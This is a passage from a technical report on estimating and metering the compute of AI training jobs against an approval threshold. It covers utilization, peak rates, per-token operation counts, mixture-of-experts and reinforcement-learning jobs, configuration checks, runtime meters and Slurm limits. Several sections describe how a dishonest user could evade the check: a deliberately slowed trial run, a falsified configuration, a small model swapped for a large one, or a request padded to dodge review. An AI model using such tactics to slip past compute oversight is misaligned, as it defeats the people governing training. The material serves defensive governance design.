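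Saving checkpoints more frequently interrupts training more but reduces the work lost in each crash. Reflection changed how often it saved as part of a set of fixes before the last fifth of its steps, and the productive share rose to 92%. A utilization figure from last month's run may therefore be out of date.

### Which peak rate to use

Utilization is a percentage of a chip's peak rate, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's 16-bit peak for the H100 is 989 teraFLOP/s, the product of 132 processing units, 4,096 operations per unit per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. In 8-bit arithmetic, each unit does twice as many operations per cycle, so the peak is 1,978 teraFLOP/s.

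Specification sheets may also list a "sparse" rate, usually double the normal ("dense") one. It applies only if half the model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* calls this rate relevant only for inference, and a laboratory should ignore it for ordinary training. An H100's sparse 16-bit rate is almost the same as its dense 8-bit rate, so an unlabeled figure of about 1,979 teraFLOP/s could be either.

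In the formula, the utilization and the peak rate have to belong together. If each chip in the example job performs 396 teraFLOP/s, its utilization is 40% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak, and both lead to the same total. The error comes from combining one of these percentages with the other peak:

| Utilization | Peak rate (teraFLOP/s) | Estimate for the example job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
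| 40% | 989 | 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Correct |
| 20% | 1,978 | 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Correct |
| 40% | 1,978 | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Twice the true total |
| 20% | 989 | 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Half the true total |

The mistake is easy to make because there is no agreed convention. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always divides by the 16-bit peak, while other authors use the peak of the format the job ran in. A utilization figure can't be used for this purpose unless the peak rate is reported with it.

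Many jobs use several formats at once. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak for them, weighted by how many operations run in each format. If half of a job's operations on H100s were 8-bit and half 16-bit, the effective peak would be

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 989 + 0.5 ÷ 1,978) ≈ 1,319 teraFLOP/s

This is below the simple average because the 16-bit half takes longer. In one run on 6,144 newer NVIDIA chips (GB200s), engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit only. Training speed stayed about the same, but MFU rose because its denominator, the peak throughput, was lower.

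When a training job uses several number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak throughput of the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total compute. That works for an upper bound, but an estimate then needs a utilization measured against the same peak.

Some chips can exceed their stated peak, although the ceiling also assumes that none can. *LLMQ* (2025) reports two consumer GPUs that exceeded theirs by about 3% and 8% on a large matrix multiplication, while the L40S, a datacenter chip, reached only three-quarters of its advertised rate. A laboratory can run the same test on its own chips in a few minutes.

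### What recent jobs achieve

The most useful recent evidence comes from NVIDIA. Pedersen and colleagues collected the MFU of 608 training jobs that one of its research groups ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The other figures in the table are for Beam and for two benchmarks in NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). All the figures are percentages of the 16-bit peak.

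| Workload | Accelerators | MFU | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 608 jobs at NVIDIA | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% on average | Ordinary research jobs |
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 B300s | 21% | Full run, steady training |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100s | 37% | Tuned benchmark, in 8-bit |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100s | 32% | Tuned benchmark, in 16-bit |

These figures are lower than the 40% in the example. NVIDIA considered 35% to 50% healthy, but an internal review found an average of about 20% across a group of its clusters. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for a language model if nothing else is known. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* quotes a higher figure, 55.2%, for ByteDance's MegaScale system, which trained a model of 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. The example job would perform 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP at 55.2% and 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP at Beam's 21%.

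Part of the gap is due to the type of model. Beam, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many small sub-networks ("experts"). DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters in NVIDIA's count but uses 37 billion per token. The chips must store all the experts and pass tokens between them, but do little arithmetic per token. Without special software, this traffic can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. The matrix multiplications are also smaller and suit the chips less well. They take up about 70% of the running time for the largest Llama 3 model, which is dense, and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

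NVIDIA's benchmarks forced each expert to receive an equal number of tokens. In real training, some experts get more work than others, so the true figures are probably lower. The example job trains a dense model, so 40% is a reasonable guess for it, but it would be a poor guess for a mixture-of-experts model of the same cost.

Longer texts also lower the reported MFU. Beam's fell to 13.7% in a later phase with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000. Part of this drop may come from Reflection's counting method, which leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another. These operations made up about 2% of the total in pre-training, but their share grows as texts get longer.

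### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model has to generate its own training data. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that generation took 49% and 58% of each step on two workloads, and cites earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%. A model generates one token at a time and reads its parameters from memory for each one, so the chips are mostly idle while data arrives from memory.

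GPUs also wait for the longest answer. In many systems, training can't start until every answer in the batch is complete, and a few are much longer than the rest. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the writing phase. Some newer systems, including Reflection's, avoid much of this idle time by writing and training at the same time on separate chips.

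Suppose a reinforcement learning job spends 70% of its time generating outputs at 5% utilization (an assumed figure) and 30% training at 40%. Its overall utilization is 15.5%, so the example's GPU-hours would yield only 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap on GPU-hours that assumes 40% utilization would overstate this job's compute by a factor of 2.6.

The uncertainty is also larger than in pre-training. Reflection's reinforcement learning run used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. At the peak rate that Reflection uses for its MFU figures, those GPUs could have delivered at most about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At 5% utilization the run would have used 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold of 10^25, but at 20% it would have exceeded that threshold.

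### Can a trial run or past runs narrow the range?

A short trial run can replace most of the guesswork with a measurement. Lin and colleagues found that nearly all steps of a slow job are slow to the same degree. The median step had the same slowdown as the whole job, and nine in ten steps were at most 6% worse, so a few steps are enough to measure the speed of steady training.

The trial needs the same model, number format and number of chips as the full run, because communication and waiting depend on how the program divides the work. It also has to run longer than the warm-up, which lasted most of an hour for Beam. Two hours on the example's 2,048 H100s would use 4,096 GPU-hours, only 0.6% of the job. However, the trial gives little information about failures over the next two weeks, or about a later phase with longer texts.

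A dishonest user could also deliberately lower utilization during a trial to get a low estimate. Pedersen and colleagues describe a team that accidentally left a debugging option on, and turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5. A user could leave such an option on, show the approvers a trial at 18% utilization, and then run the real job at 45%. The estimate would be 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the true total would be 1.1 × 10^24.

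Past runs are harder to fake, and they narrow the range a lot if they closely resemble the new one. In NVIDIA's records, 11 jobs on 736 GPUs averaged 24.2% utilization with a spread of 0.4 percentage points. The 49 jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35.0% with a spread of 9.1 points. If the example's team had averaged 40% on past runs with the smaller spread, the estimate would run from 9.7 to 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the threshold. With the larger spread, it would run from 7.6 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the team couldn't tell whether the job would cross the threshold.

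The recorded MFU can be wrong because it depends on a formula for the operations per token, and that formula may be wrong. An NVIDIA job running a mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs was recorded at 54%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the company. Its software had overstated the size of the experts, and the correct figure was 18%.

Pedersen and colleagues found this using counters on the chips, which record how often the matrix units are active and at what clock speed. The counters need no information about the model, and for jobs on 768 or more GPUs their results were within five percentage points of the reported MFU on average. They also count recomputed operations, so their results can be somewhat high. A laboratory that records both the counter results and the MFU for every large job can catch a faulty formula before anyone uses it to estimate the next run.

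## How well can compute be calculated from the model's configuration?

The configuration-based estimate multiplies the number of operations each token requires by the number of tokens in the run. The MFU formula uses the same number of operations per token, but multiplies it by training speed. The estimate is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. For the example job, the simplest version of the calculation gives 9.66 × 10^23 FLOP, 3.4% below the threshold. A more complete version gives 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, so the job would need approval.

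### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of similar layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. A matrix that turns a list of 8,192 numbers into another of the same length has about 67 million parameters. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number from the first list and adds the result to a running sum, so each parameter requires two operations.

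That covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI explains that this involves calculating, for each layer, how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. Updating the parameters adds almost no compute because it happens once per batch of many tokens.

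With P parameters and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

and for the example job

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2.3 × 10^12 = 9.66 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40% utilization, 2,048 H100s would finish this in 13.8 days, just inside the time limit.

A few parameters aren't used in arithmetic. The embedding table holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the program looks up that token's list instead of multiplying. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves these parameters out of P. In the example model, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would put about 1.05 billion parameters in this table, so including them in P would make 6PD overstate the compute by 1.5%.

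Different counting conventions can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI warns that some tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. That would put the example job at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Peak rates are usually calculated by counting them as two, so an approval threshold should use the same convention.

### What the scheduler has to read

To calculate P and D itself, the scheduler needs more than a label such as "70B" in the configuration file. The program builds the model from its dimensions and may not use the label. The values below are assumptions for the example job.

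| Field | Example job | Use in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 80 | Parameters and attention |
| Width (how many numbers represent a token inside the model) | 8,192 | Parameters and attention |
| Sizes of the matrices within a layer | Total of 70 billion parameters | Parameters |
| Vocabulary size | 128,000 | Parameters |
| Context length (tokens in one training text) | 8,192 | Tokens and attention |
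| Batch size | 1,024 texts | Tokens |
| Number of steps | 274,000 | Tokens |
| Experts per layer and per token | None | Active parameters |

The number of tokens is the product of context length, batch size and steps. The size of the dataset is a poor substitute because a program can read the same data many times. One model in the European Commission's list of examples has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An estimate based on the size of the dataset would have been 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

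The formula also leaves out any steps that the program repeats after a crash, which an approval total should include.

### Attention and long texts

Part of the work in attention multiplies tokens' numbers with one another instead of with parameters, so 6PD misses it. Kaplan and colleagues give the missing part of the forward pass as 2 × layers × context length × width. Training takes three times as much, so the addition per token is

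6 × layers × context length × width

For the example job, attention requires 6 × 80 × 8,192 × 8,192, or about 3.2 × 10^10, operations per token. The parameters require 4.2 × 10^11, so attention adds 7.7% and brings the job's total to 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP.

This figure leaves out operations that training doesn't need. A language model learns to predict the next token, so the program hides ("masks") all later tokens, and on average a token attends to only half of the text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also skips the masked half and gets the same term. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) counts the full matrix of token pairs, which doubles the 6 to 12.

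| Context length | Added by attention, masked half skipped | Total for the example job | Total with the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.9% | 9.85 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.003 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8,192 | 7.7% | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.11 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 131,072 | 123% | 2.15 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP |

If the laboratory leaves out the masked half of attention, the job crosses the threshold at a context length of about 3,800 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, whether the job needs approval depends on whether the laboratory counts that half. Leaving it out fits the definition of utilization better, because that definition includes only the operations that training requires.

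Reported utilization also depends on whether the calculation counts the masked half of the attention matrix. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports utilization of 38.9% without the masked half and 43.7% with it, for the same training setup. If a laboratory uses one convention for utilization and the other for counting operations, its two compute estimates will differ by about 12%, even if both are otherwise exact.

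The example's 40% utilization has a similar problem, because the calculation behind it (942 tokens per second on each chip) used six operations per parameter and left out attention. With attention included, the same speed corresponds to 43.1% utilization, and the hardware-based estimate for 14 days rises from 9.8 × 10^23 to 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 40% already includes attention, each chip processes fewer than 942 tokens per second, and the run needs 14.9 days for all 2.3 trillion tokens. The scheduler would then end the job after 14 days at 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the threshold, and the run would cross the threshold in a second job.

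Many runs use more than one context length. Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula, 6PD, with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens but spent about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. They consider the gap small and recommend 6PD for most purposes, which is reasonable for a regulator who accepts errors of 30%. But the gap is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the example laboratory's threshold. With the same mixture of lengths, the example job would total about 1.10 × 10^24 FLOP, so the scheduler has to read the context length of every phase.

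The estimate can also be too high, because programs often pack several short texts into one context and prevent attention between them. If each 8,192-token context in the example held four separate texts of 2,048 tokens, attention would add only 1.9%, and the job would stay below the threshold. The scheduler should assume that each context holds one long text unless it can confirm how the program packs its data.

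### When is attention small enough to ignore?

The Commission accepts 6PD for "large" dense models. A footnote in its guidelines defines a model as large if its number of parameters is significantly greater than one twelfth of the context length. The guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, but their paper compares the context length with the model's width, not its number of parameters.

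As written, the footnote's condition excludes almost no models. At a context length of 131,072, the threshold is one twelfth of that, or about 10,900 parameters, and any modern language model has far more. The example model has 70 billion, so it meets the condition even though 6PD would miss more than half of its compute.

The comparison with width follows from the two terms. In a standard transformer, the layers contain about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so

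attention ÷ parameter operations = (6 × layers × context × width) ÷ (6 × 12 × layers × width²) = context ÷ (12 × width)

At a context length of 131,072, the example model correctly fails the test because its width of 8,192 is less than one twelfth of the context length, about 10,900. But a model that barely passes can still use about as much compute on attention as on everything else, even though Kaplan and colleagues call attention compute relatively small once the width exceeds this threshold. They left the attention term out because most of their models were much wider than that.

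A laboratory that wants an error below 5% should skip the attention term only if the model's width is at least 1.7 times the context length. For the example model, this limits the context to about 4,900 tokens. Attention tends to add a larger share in small models because they are narrower. With a width of 1,024 and a context length of 4,096, it adds about a third, which is more than the Commission's 30% margin. Since the scheduler needs the model's dimensions anyway, it is easier to include the term every time.

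### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token. Using the total gives a much higher compute estimate. DeepSeek (2024) published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to show the size of the error. It reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak rate. At the 16-bit peak, those GPU-hours could have delivered at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

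| Method | Estimate for pre-training | Share of the 16-bit ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD with total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 628% |
| 6PD with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| DeepSeek's count of operations per token, times tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 39% |
| GPU-hours × peak rate × reported utilization | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 39% |

Using total parameters gives a figure 18 times too high, more than the chips DeepSeek used could have computed. Much of the training was in 8-bit numbers, but even the chips' 8-bit ceiling is only a third of that estimate. The mistake would put the model at six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when its pre-training used about a third of the threshold. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP with its own formulas, so the order of magnitude is not in doubt.

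The last two rows agree almost exactly, but they aren't independent. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 GPUs processed about 273 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 per GPU each second. Multiplying that speed by their 250 billion operations per token gives the rate from which they calculated utilization. If the 250 billion figure were wrong, both rows would be wrong by the same proportion. Their agreement confirms only that the GPU-hours fit the number of tokens and the measured speed. The GPU-hours may also have been calculated rather than measured, because they exactly equal DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens.

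The 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP is 13% more than 6PD with active parameters, mainly because of attention. At DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168 and a context length of 4,096, the attention term above adds only 5%. The rest of the gap probably arises because the combined width of its attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens, is far larger than the model's width. The full formula in Kaplan and colleagues' paper uses this combined width, which equals the model's width in many models. A scheduler should read the two widths separately.

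It can also calculate the active parameters from the configuration. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the size of each part of DeepSeek-V3:

- Each expert has 44 million parameters, and most layers have 257 experts.
- A token passes through nine of them: one that every token uses and eight that the model selects. That makes 396 million active parameters out of 11.3 billion.
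- Attention adds 187 million parameters per layer.

Over 61 layers, and with the output layer included, this comes to about 36.6 billion. (The first three layers have no experts but do the same amount of work per token.)

The number of experts selected per token changes the compute without changing the model's total size. Raising it from eight to 16 would add about 20 billion active parameters and increase 6PD by 55%, but the change couldn't be detected from the checkpoint's file size.

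### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The configuration fixes the number of tokens in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning nobody knows at submission how many tokens the model will generate. Besta and colleagues divide each round of reinforcement learning into three stages: the model generates several responses to each prompt, a program or other models assess them, and training adjusts the model. The compute for each stage grows with the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the length of the responses.

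The operations per token also depend on the training method. The table follows from their formulas if we ignore attention and assume that all the models involved have P parameters and that training uses each response once.

| Method | What it runs | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The model and a frozen reference copy, on ready-made pairs of responses | 8P |
| GRPO with an automatic checker | The same two, plus generation | 10P |
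| GRPO with a reward model | The same, plus a model that scores responses | 12P |
| PPO | The same, plus a "critic" that trains alongside the model | 20P |

DPO's compute is about as predictable as pre-training's because its data exists beforehand. For the other methods, response length matters most. Suppose the example model is trained for 2,000 steps of GRPO with an automatic checker, using 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. If responses average 4,000 tokens, the job uses about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If they average 16,000, it uses about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The limit of 10^23 FLOP suggested earlier for further training of a strong model lies between the two. Past runs are an uncertain guide to response length, since responses often grow longer as a model learns to reason.

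The scheduler can still calculate a maximum if the configuration limits response length. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the job can perform up to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the lower estimate. This is a true maximum only if the configuration also limits how many responses the program generates, not just how many it trains on, because some methods discard prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong and generate more responses to replace them. The number of steps may also have no fixed limit. Besta and colleagues describe a loop that can continue until the model stops improving, and a job like that needs its compute budget approved in instalments.

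Generating synthetic data requires only the forward pass, or 2P operations per token, but the total depends on how many samples the user discards, which isn't known in advance. To collect 100 billion good tokens, the example model would perform 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP if the user kept half of the output, but 1.4 × 10^23 if they kept a tenth. A configuration that specifies only the size of the finished dataset is therefore a poor basis for estimating the job's compute. The scheduler should ask for the maximum number of tokens the job may generate.

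### Counting the operations in a trial step

Each new design needs its own formula. 6PD gives far too low a figure for convolutional networks, which apply the same parameters at many positions in an image. By Epoch AI's formula, a layer with 16 small filters has 2,000 parameters but performs 160 million operations on one 400 × 400 image. That is 80,000 per parameter, instead of the two that 6PD assumes for a forward pass. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a separate count for a language model that replaces attention with a design whose compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

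An alternative is to run one training step and count its operations automatically. PyTorch, the software library behind most large models, includes a tool called FlopCounterMode that intercepts each operation, reads the sizes of its matrices and applies a formula for that type of operation. It doesn't need the real data or the full cluster, because PyTorch can run a program with placeholders that have a size but no contents. In the example job, a step covers 8.4 million tokens and takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so 274,000 steps take about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP.

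Automatic counts can be too high or too low. Epoch AI found that such tools can be very inaccurate and that they ignore operations they have no formula for. This is a serious risk for large models, because engineers often replace standard operations with faster custom code. If the tool missed attention in the example job, it would report 9.66 × 10^23 FLOP and the job would pass. In DeepSeek-V3, the experts hold more than 60% of the active parameters, so a tool that couldn't count a custom operation for them would miss most of the compute.

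Other errors make the count too high. A counter that uses the full attention matrix would report 1.11 × 10^24 for the example job. The tool also counts recomputed activations.

The laboratory can catch the worst errors by dividing the operation count by the product of the number of tokens and the number of active parameters. The result should be slightly above six for a dense model trained on short texts. If it is four, the count is probably missing operations, and if it is eight, the count probably includes recomputation. The tool should also list every operation it couldn't count, so that the scheduler can reject an incomplete estimate.

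The chips may not perform the operations that the program appears to request. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *DNNAbacus*, studied small image networks on two desktop GPUs and found that the software used different convolution methods depending on the batch size and other settings. One of these methods replaces multiplications with additions. Language models rely mostly on ordinary matrix multiplication, so this should matter less for them.

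A trial step also doesn't show how many steps will follow or whether they will be like it. The program could start with short texts and switch to long ones later. A dishonest user could write a program that builds a small model during the trial and a large one afterwards.

### Does the configuration describe the job?

The same objection applies to the whole method, because the configuration is only a declaration and an agent can write a false one. A user with custom code may have no configuration file.

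If code has no readable configuration, the scheduler can instead use the job's maximum possible compute, calculated from the number of accelerators, their peak rate and the time limit. The example job would then count as 2.45 × 10^24 FLOP and need approval. Users would have a reason to supply a configuration, because it could only lower the estimate. The laboratory could also accept configurations only from its standard training software, which builds the model from the same file that the scheduler reads.

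Where there is a configuration, the scheduler can check it against the request. Dividing the configuration-based estimate by the ceiling gives the utilization that the job would need in order to finish exactly at its time limit:

implied utilization = configuration-based estimate ÷ (accelerators × time limit × peak rate)

For the example job, this is 1.04 × 10^24 ÷ 2.45 × 10^24, or about 42%, which is plausible for a dense model. The check is useful because a user who lowers the denominator by requesting fewer chips or less time actually gets less.

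| Declaration | Implied utilization | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Example job as described | 42% | Consistent |
| Same request, but 7 billion parameters | About 4% | Understated model, padded time limit or very inefficient code |
| Full example run in a job limited to one day | 594% | The run will continue in later jobs |
| DeepSeek-V3 with total parameters | 628% | Total parameters in place of active ones |

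An implied utilization above 100% means the declared work can't fit into the request, so the scheduler should reject the job or return it for correction. It can do this automatically if it uses the peak rate for the right number format. A low result is harder to interpret because users often request twice the time they need, which halves the implied utilization, and reinforcement learning can run at 15% without anything being wrong. The user can often resolve the question by shortening the time limit, which also lowers the ceiling on the job's compute.

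The check can't detect a modest lie. If a dense run really needs 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP and the user declares 2.1 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion, the estimate falls to 9.5 × 10^23 and the implied utilization to 39%, neither of which looks suspicious. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of estimate, but they also cite evidence that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses.

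It does, however, limit how much compute a false declaration can hide. Suppose the laboratory reviews every job with an implied utilization below 20%, and a user declares just under 10^24 FLOP. The request avoids review only if its ceiling is at most about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to 2,048 H100s for 28.6 days. At 60% utilization, the job could perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold. Reviewing every job below 35% would reduce that to about 1.7 × 10^24. But the average job in NVIDIA's records ran at 25%, so the stricter rule would also send many honest users to the approvers.

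## How can metering halt a job at the threshold?

Metering counts a job's compute while the job runs, so the laboratory doesn't have to guess the utilization in advance or rely on the configuration file. But a job stopped at the threshold has already used all the compute the threshold allows.

If the example job ran at 45% utilization until its 14-day time limit, it would perform 1.10 × 10^24 FLOP. It would reach the 10^24 threshold after 12.7 days, or about 624,000 GPU-hours. A meter should stop it there unless the approvers have approved more compute.

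### From a reading to a halt

The meter is a program that runs outside the job, where the user can't change it. Every few minutes it goes through the same steps:

1. Measure the job's compute since the last reading.
2. Add it to the run's total in the ledger, which also includes earlier jobs.
3. Project when the total will reach the threshold.
4. Warn the user and the approvers if that will happen before the time limit.
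5. Shortly before the crossing, tell the program to save a checkpoint.
6. Halt the job if nobody has approved more compute.
7. Keep it halted until the approvers decide.

The projection in the third step is a division:

time to crossing = (T − C) ÷ R

where T is the threshold, C the total so far and R the current rate. After ten days the example job has performed 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. It has 2.1 × 10^23 left and uses 7.9 × 10^22 a day, so the crossing is 2.7 days away.

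R, the rate of compute use, should be averaged over several hours or a day. A job that has just crashed has a rate near zero, so a projection from the last ten minutes would put the threshold crossing far too late. If several jobs count toward the same total, R is their combined rate, and a second job can make the crossing come much sooner.

The meter can also calculate the earliest possible crossing by using the chips' peak rate for R. On day 10, that crossing is 1.2 days away. If the next reading comes before then, a 16-bit job can't cross the threshold between readings.

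Readings don't have to be very frequent. In ten minutes at 45% utilization, the example job performs 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so a job that crosses the threshold just after one reading overshoots it by less than 0.1% before the next one. Larger clusters need more frequent readings, since 100,000 H100s would overshoot by up to 2.7% in the same ten minutes.

When a reading is missing because the network or the meter has failed, the meter should assume that the chips ran at peak rate. An hour without readings then adds 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP to the example's total, about twice what the job performs in that time. The user loses less than 1% of the allowance, and nobody gains compute by interrupting the readings.

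A fixed percentage, such as the 80% suggested above for instalments, is a poor trigger for the warning on larger clusters. A warning at 80% would leave the example's approvers two and a half days to respond, but only six hours if the job ran on ten times as many chips. It is better to send the warning as soon as the job is projected to use up its allowance before its time limit. In the example, the meter could do this after one day, when the job has used 8% of its allowance and the approvers still have more than 11 days to respond.

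### Four signals and whom they trust

A meter can read at least four kinds of signal, each with its own weakness.

| Signal | What it proves | Error | Whom the laboratory has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours held | The job had these chips for this long | Almost none in hours, but large in FLOP if the utilization is a guess | The scheduler and its administrators |
| Hardware activity counters | The chips' matrix units were busy | About five percentage points of utilization in NVIDIA's large jobs, plus any recomputation | The chip maker and the software that reads the counters |
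| Operations reported by the program | Nothing without a second signal | Small if the program is honest and its formula is right | The user and the program |
| Power and traffic | The chips used energy and moved data | 10.4% at the median in one small experiment | The sensors and whoever calibrated them |

GPU-hours are the most reliable signal because the scheduler allocates the chips itself. But a meter that multiplied GPU-hours by the chips' peak rate would halt the example job on day 5.7, when it had performed only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The meter has to measure the rate the chips actually achieve to halt the job on day 12.7, when it reaches the threshold.

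Hardware counters measure compute directly, but their counts include recomputed activations and don't separate training from inference. If the example program recomputed all its activations, the counters would show 60% utilization instead of 45%. The meter would then halt the job on day 9.5, at 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual count, which excludes recomputation.

The program's own report avoids that problem. The program multiplies the tokens processed so far by the operations per token, and it can separate training steps from tests of the model. But the report is no more trustworthy than the configuration file. It can also be wrong without anyone falsifying it, as in the NVIDIA job whose software reported 54% utilization when the correct figure was 18%.

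A laboratory can use one signal to check another. If the program reports much less compute than the counters do, and recomputation doesn't explain the gap, the meter should use the higher figure and alert someone. If either figure exceeds the GPU-hours ceiling, it must be wrong or the job must be using a faster number format than the one used to calculate the ceiling.

### Estimating FLOP from power and traffic

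Power and traffic readings mainly interest outside inspectors, who may need to check a developer's compute without seeing its code. A 2026 experiment tested a way to estimate compute from such readings on two NVIDIA V100s, chips several generations older than the H100. It used the power the chips drew, how often their memory was active, and how much data passed between them.

The simplest version subtracts the other uses of energy and attributes the rest to arithmetic:

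FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for memory − energy for traffic − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The test used small language-model training runs in 88 configurations, which differed, for example, in width, number of layers and text length. Each of the 200 rounds used a new random split, fitting the energy requirements on two-thirds of the configurations and testing the estimate on the rest. PyTorch's operation counter supplied the correct totals.

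This formula had a median error of 15.1% on the held-out workloads. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, so the other two signals made the simple formula slightly worse. A small neural network that used all three signals had a median error of 10.4%. The error rose on workloads designed to mislead the estimator.

A meter with a 10.4% error is too inaccurate for halting a job close to a threshold, and a longer run probably wouldn't reduce the error. The estimator read too high for some configurations and too low for others, but a two-week training run mostly uses one configuration, so a meter that reads 10% low in the first hour may still read 10% low on day 12.

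The laboratory could calibrate the meter on the first hours of the same job, using the program's count, but it would have to trust the program again. The experiment's power readings also came from sensors on the chips' boards. A separate electricity meter would depend less on the computer being checked.

The next table applies these errors to the example job, which really runs at 45% utilization.

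| Meter | Day of the halt | True compute at the halt or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours at peak rate | 5.7 | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Counters, five points too high | 11.4 | 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Power estimate, 10.4% too high | 11.5 | 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Exact reading | 12.7 | 1.00 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Counters, five points too low | No halt | 1.10 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Power estimate, 10.4% too low | No halt | 1.10 × 10^24 FLOP |

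In the last two rows, the job reaches its time limit before the meter shows 10^24, so it crosses the threshold without being halted. These metering errors matter far more than the time between readings. If a meter is 10% wrong, reading it every minute instead of every ten would make no useful difference.

### Does Slurm count while a job is running?

Slurm can meter GPU-minutes without extra software, but its users have disagreed about when it updates the count. Thompson (2023) reported in *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins* that Slurm updated a group's accumulated usage only when a job ended. If so, a limit on that total would block new jobs but never stop a running one. The example job could run for its full 14 days before any of its usage was counted.

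Nielsen (2023), in the same thread, also believed that Slurm added usage only when a job ended, and suspected the manual was wrong to say that Slurm kills running jobs at the limit. Thompson withdrew the claim three days after the first message. The counter appeared to update every five minutes, and Slurm did cancel jobs that crossed the limit.

Nielsen still thought this could happen only if somebody lowered the limit after the job had started, because a job whose request exceeds the limit shouldn't start. But Thompson had set the limit before submitting the job.

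Slurm's source code supports Thompson's second account. A function in the file *acct policy* checks whether a running job has used up its allowance. It multiplies the time the job has run, excluding suspensions, by the resources the job holds, and compares the result with the limit for a single job. It also compares the group's accumulated usage with the group's limit, and it marks the job as timed out if either limit has been reached.

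The group's counter does change during a job. SchedMD's documentation refers to usage "accumulated by running jobs", and the default interval for recalculating past usage is five minutes, which matches Thompson's observation. Nielsen's first reply was about the Slurm database, which may well receive a job's usage only when the job ends.

Nielsen's other point, that an oversized job shouldn't start, is correct in "safe" mode, which admits only jobs that can finish within the limit. In that mode, the function returns before it checks anything, so Slurm never halts a job for reaching a GPU-minute limit. The mode applies to the whole cluster, so a laboratory that uses it to refuse oversized jobs at submission needs its own meter to halt running jobs.

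A few other details affect how well Slurm's own counters work for metering:

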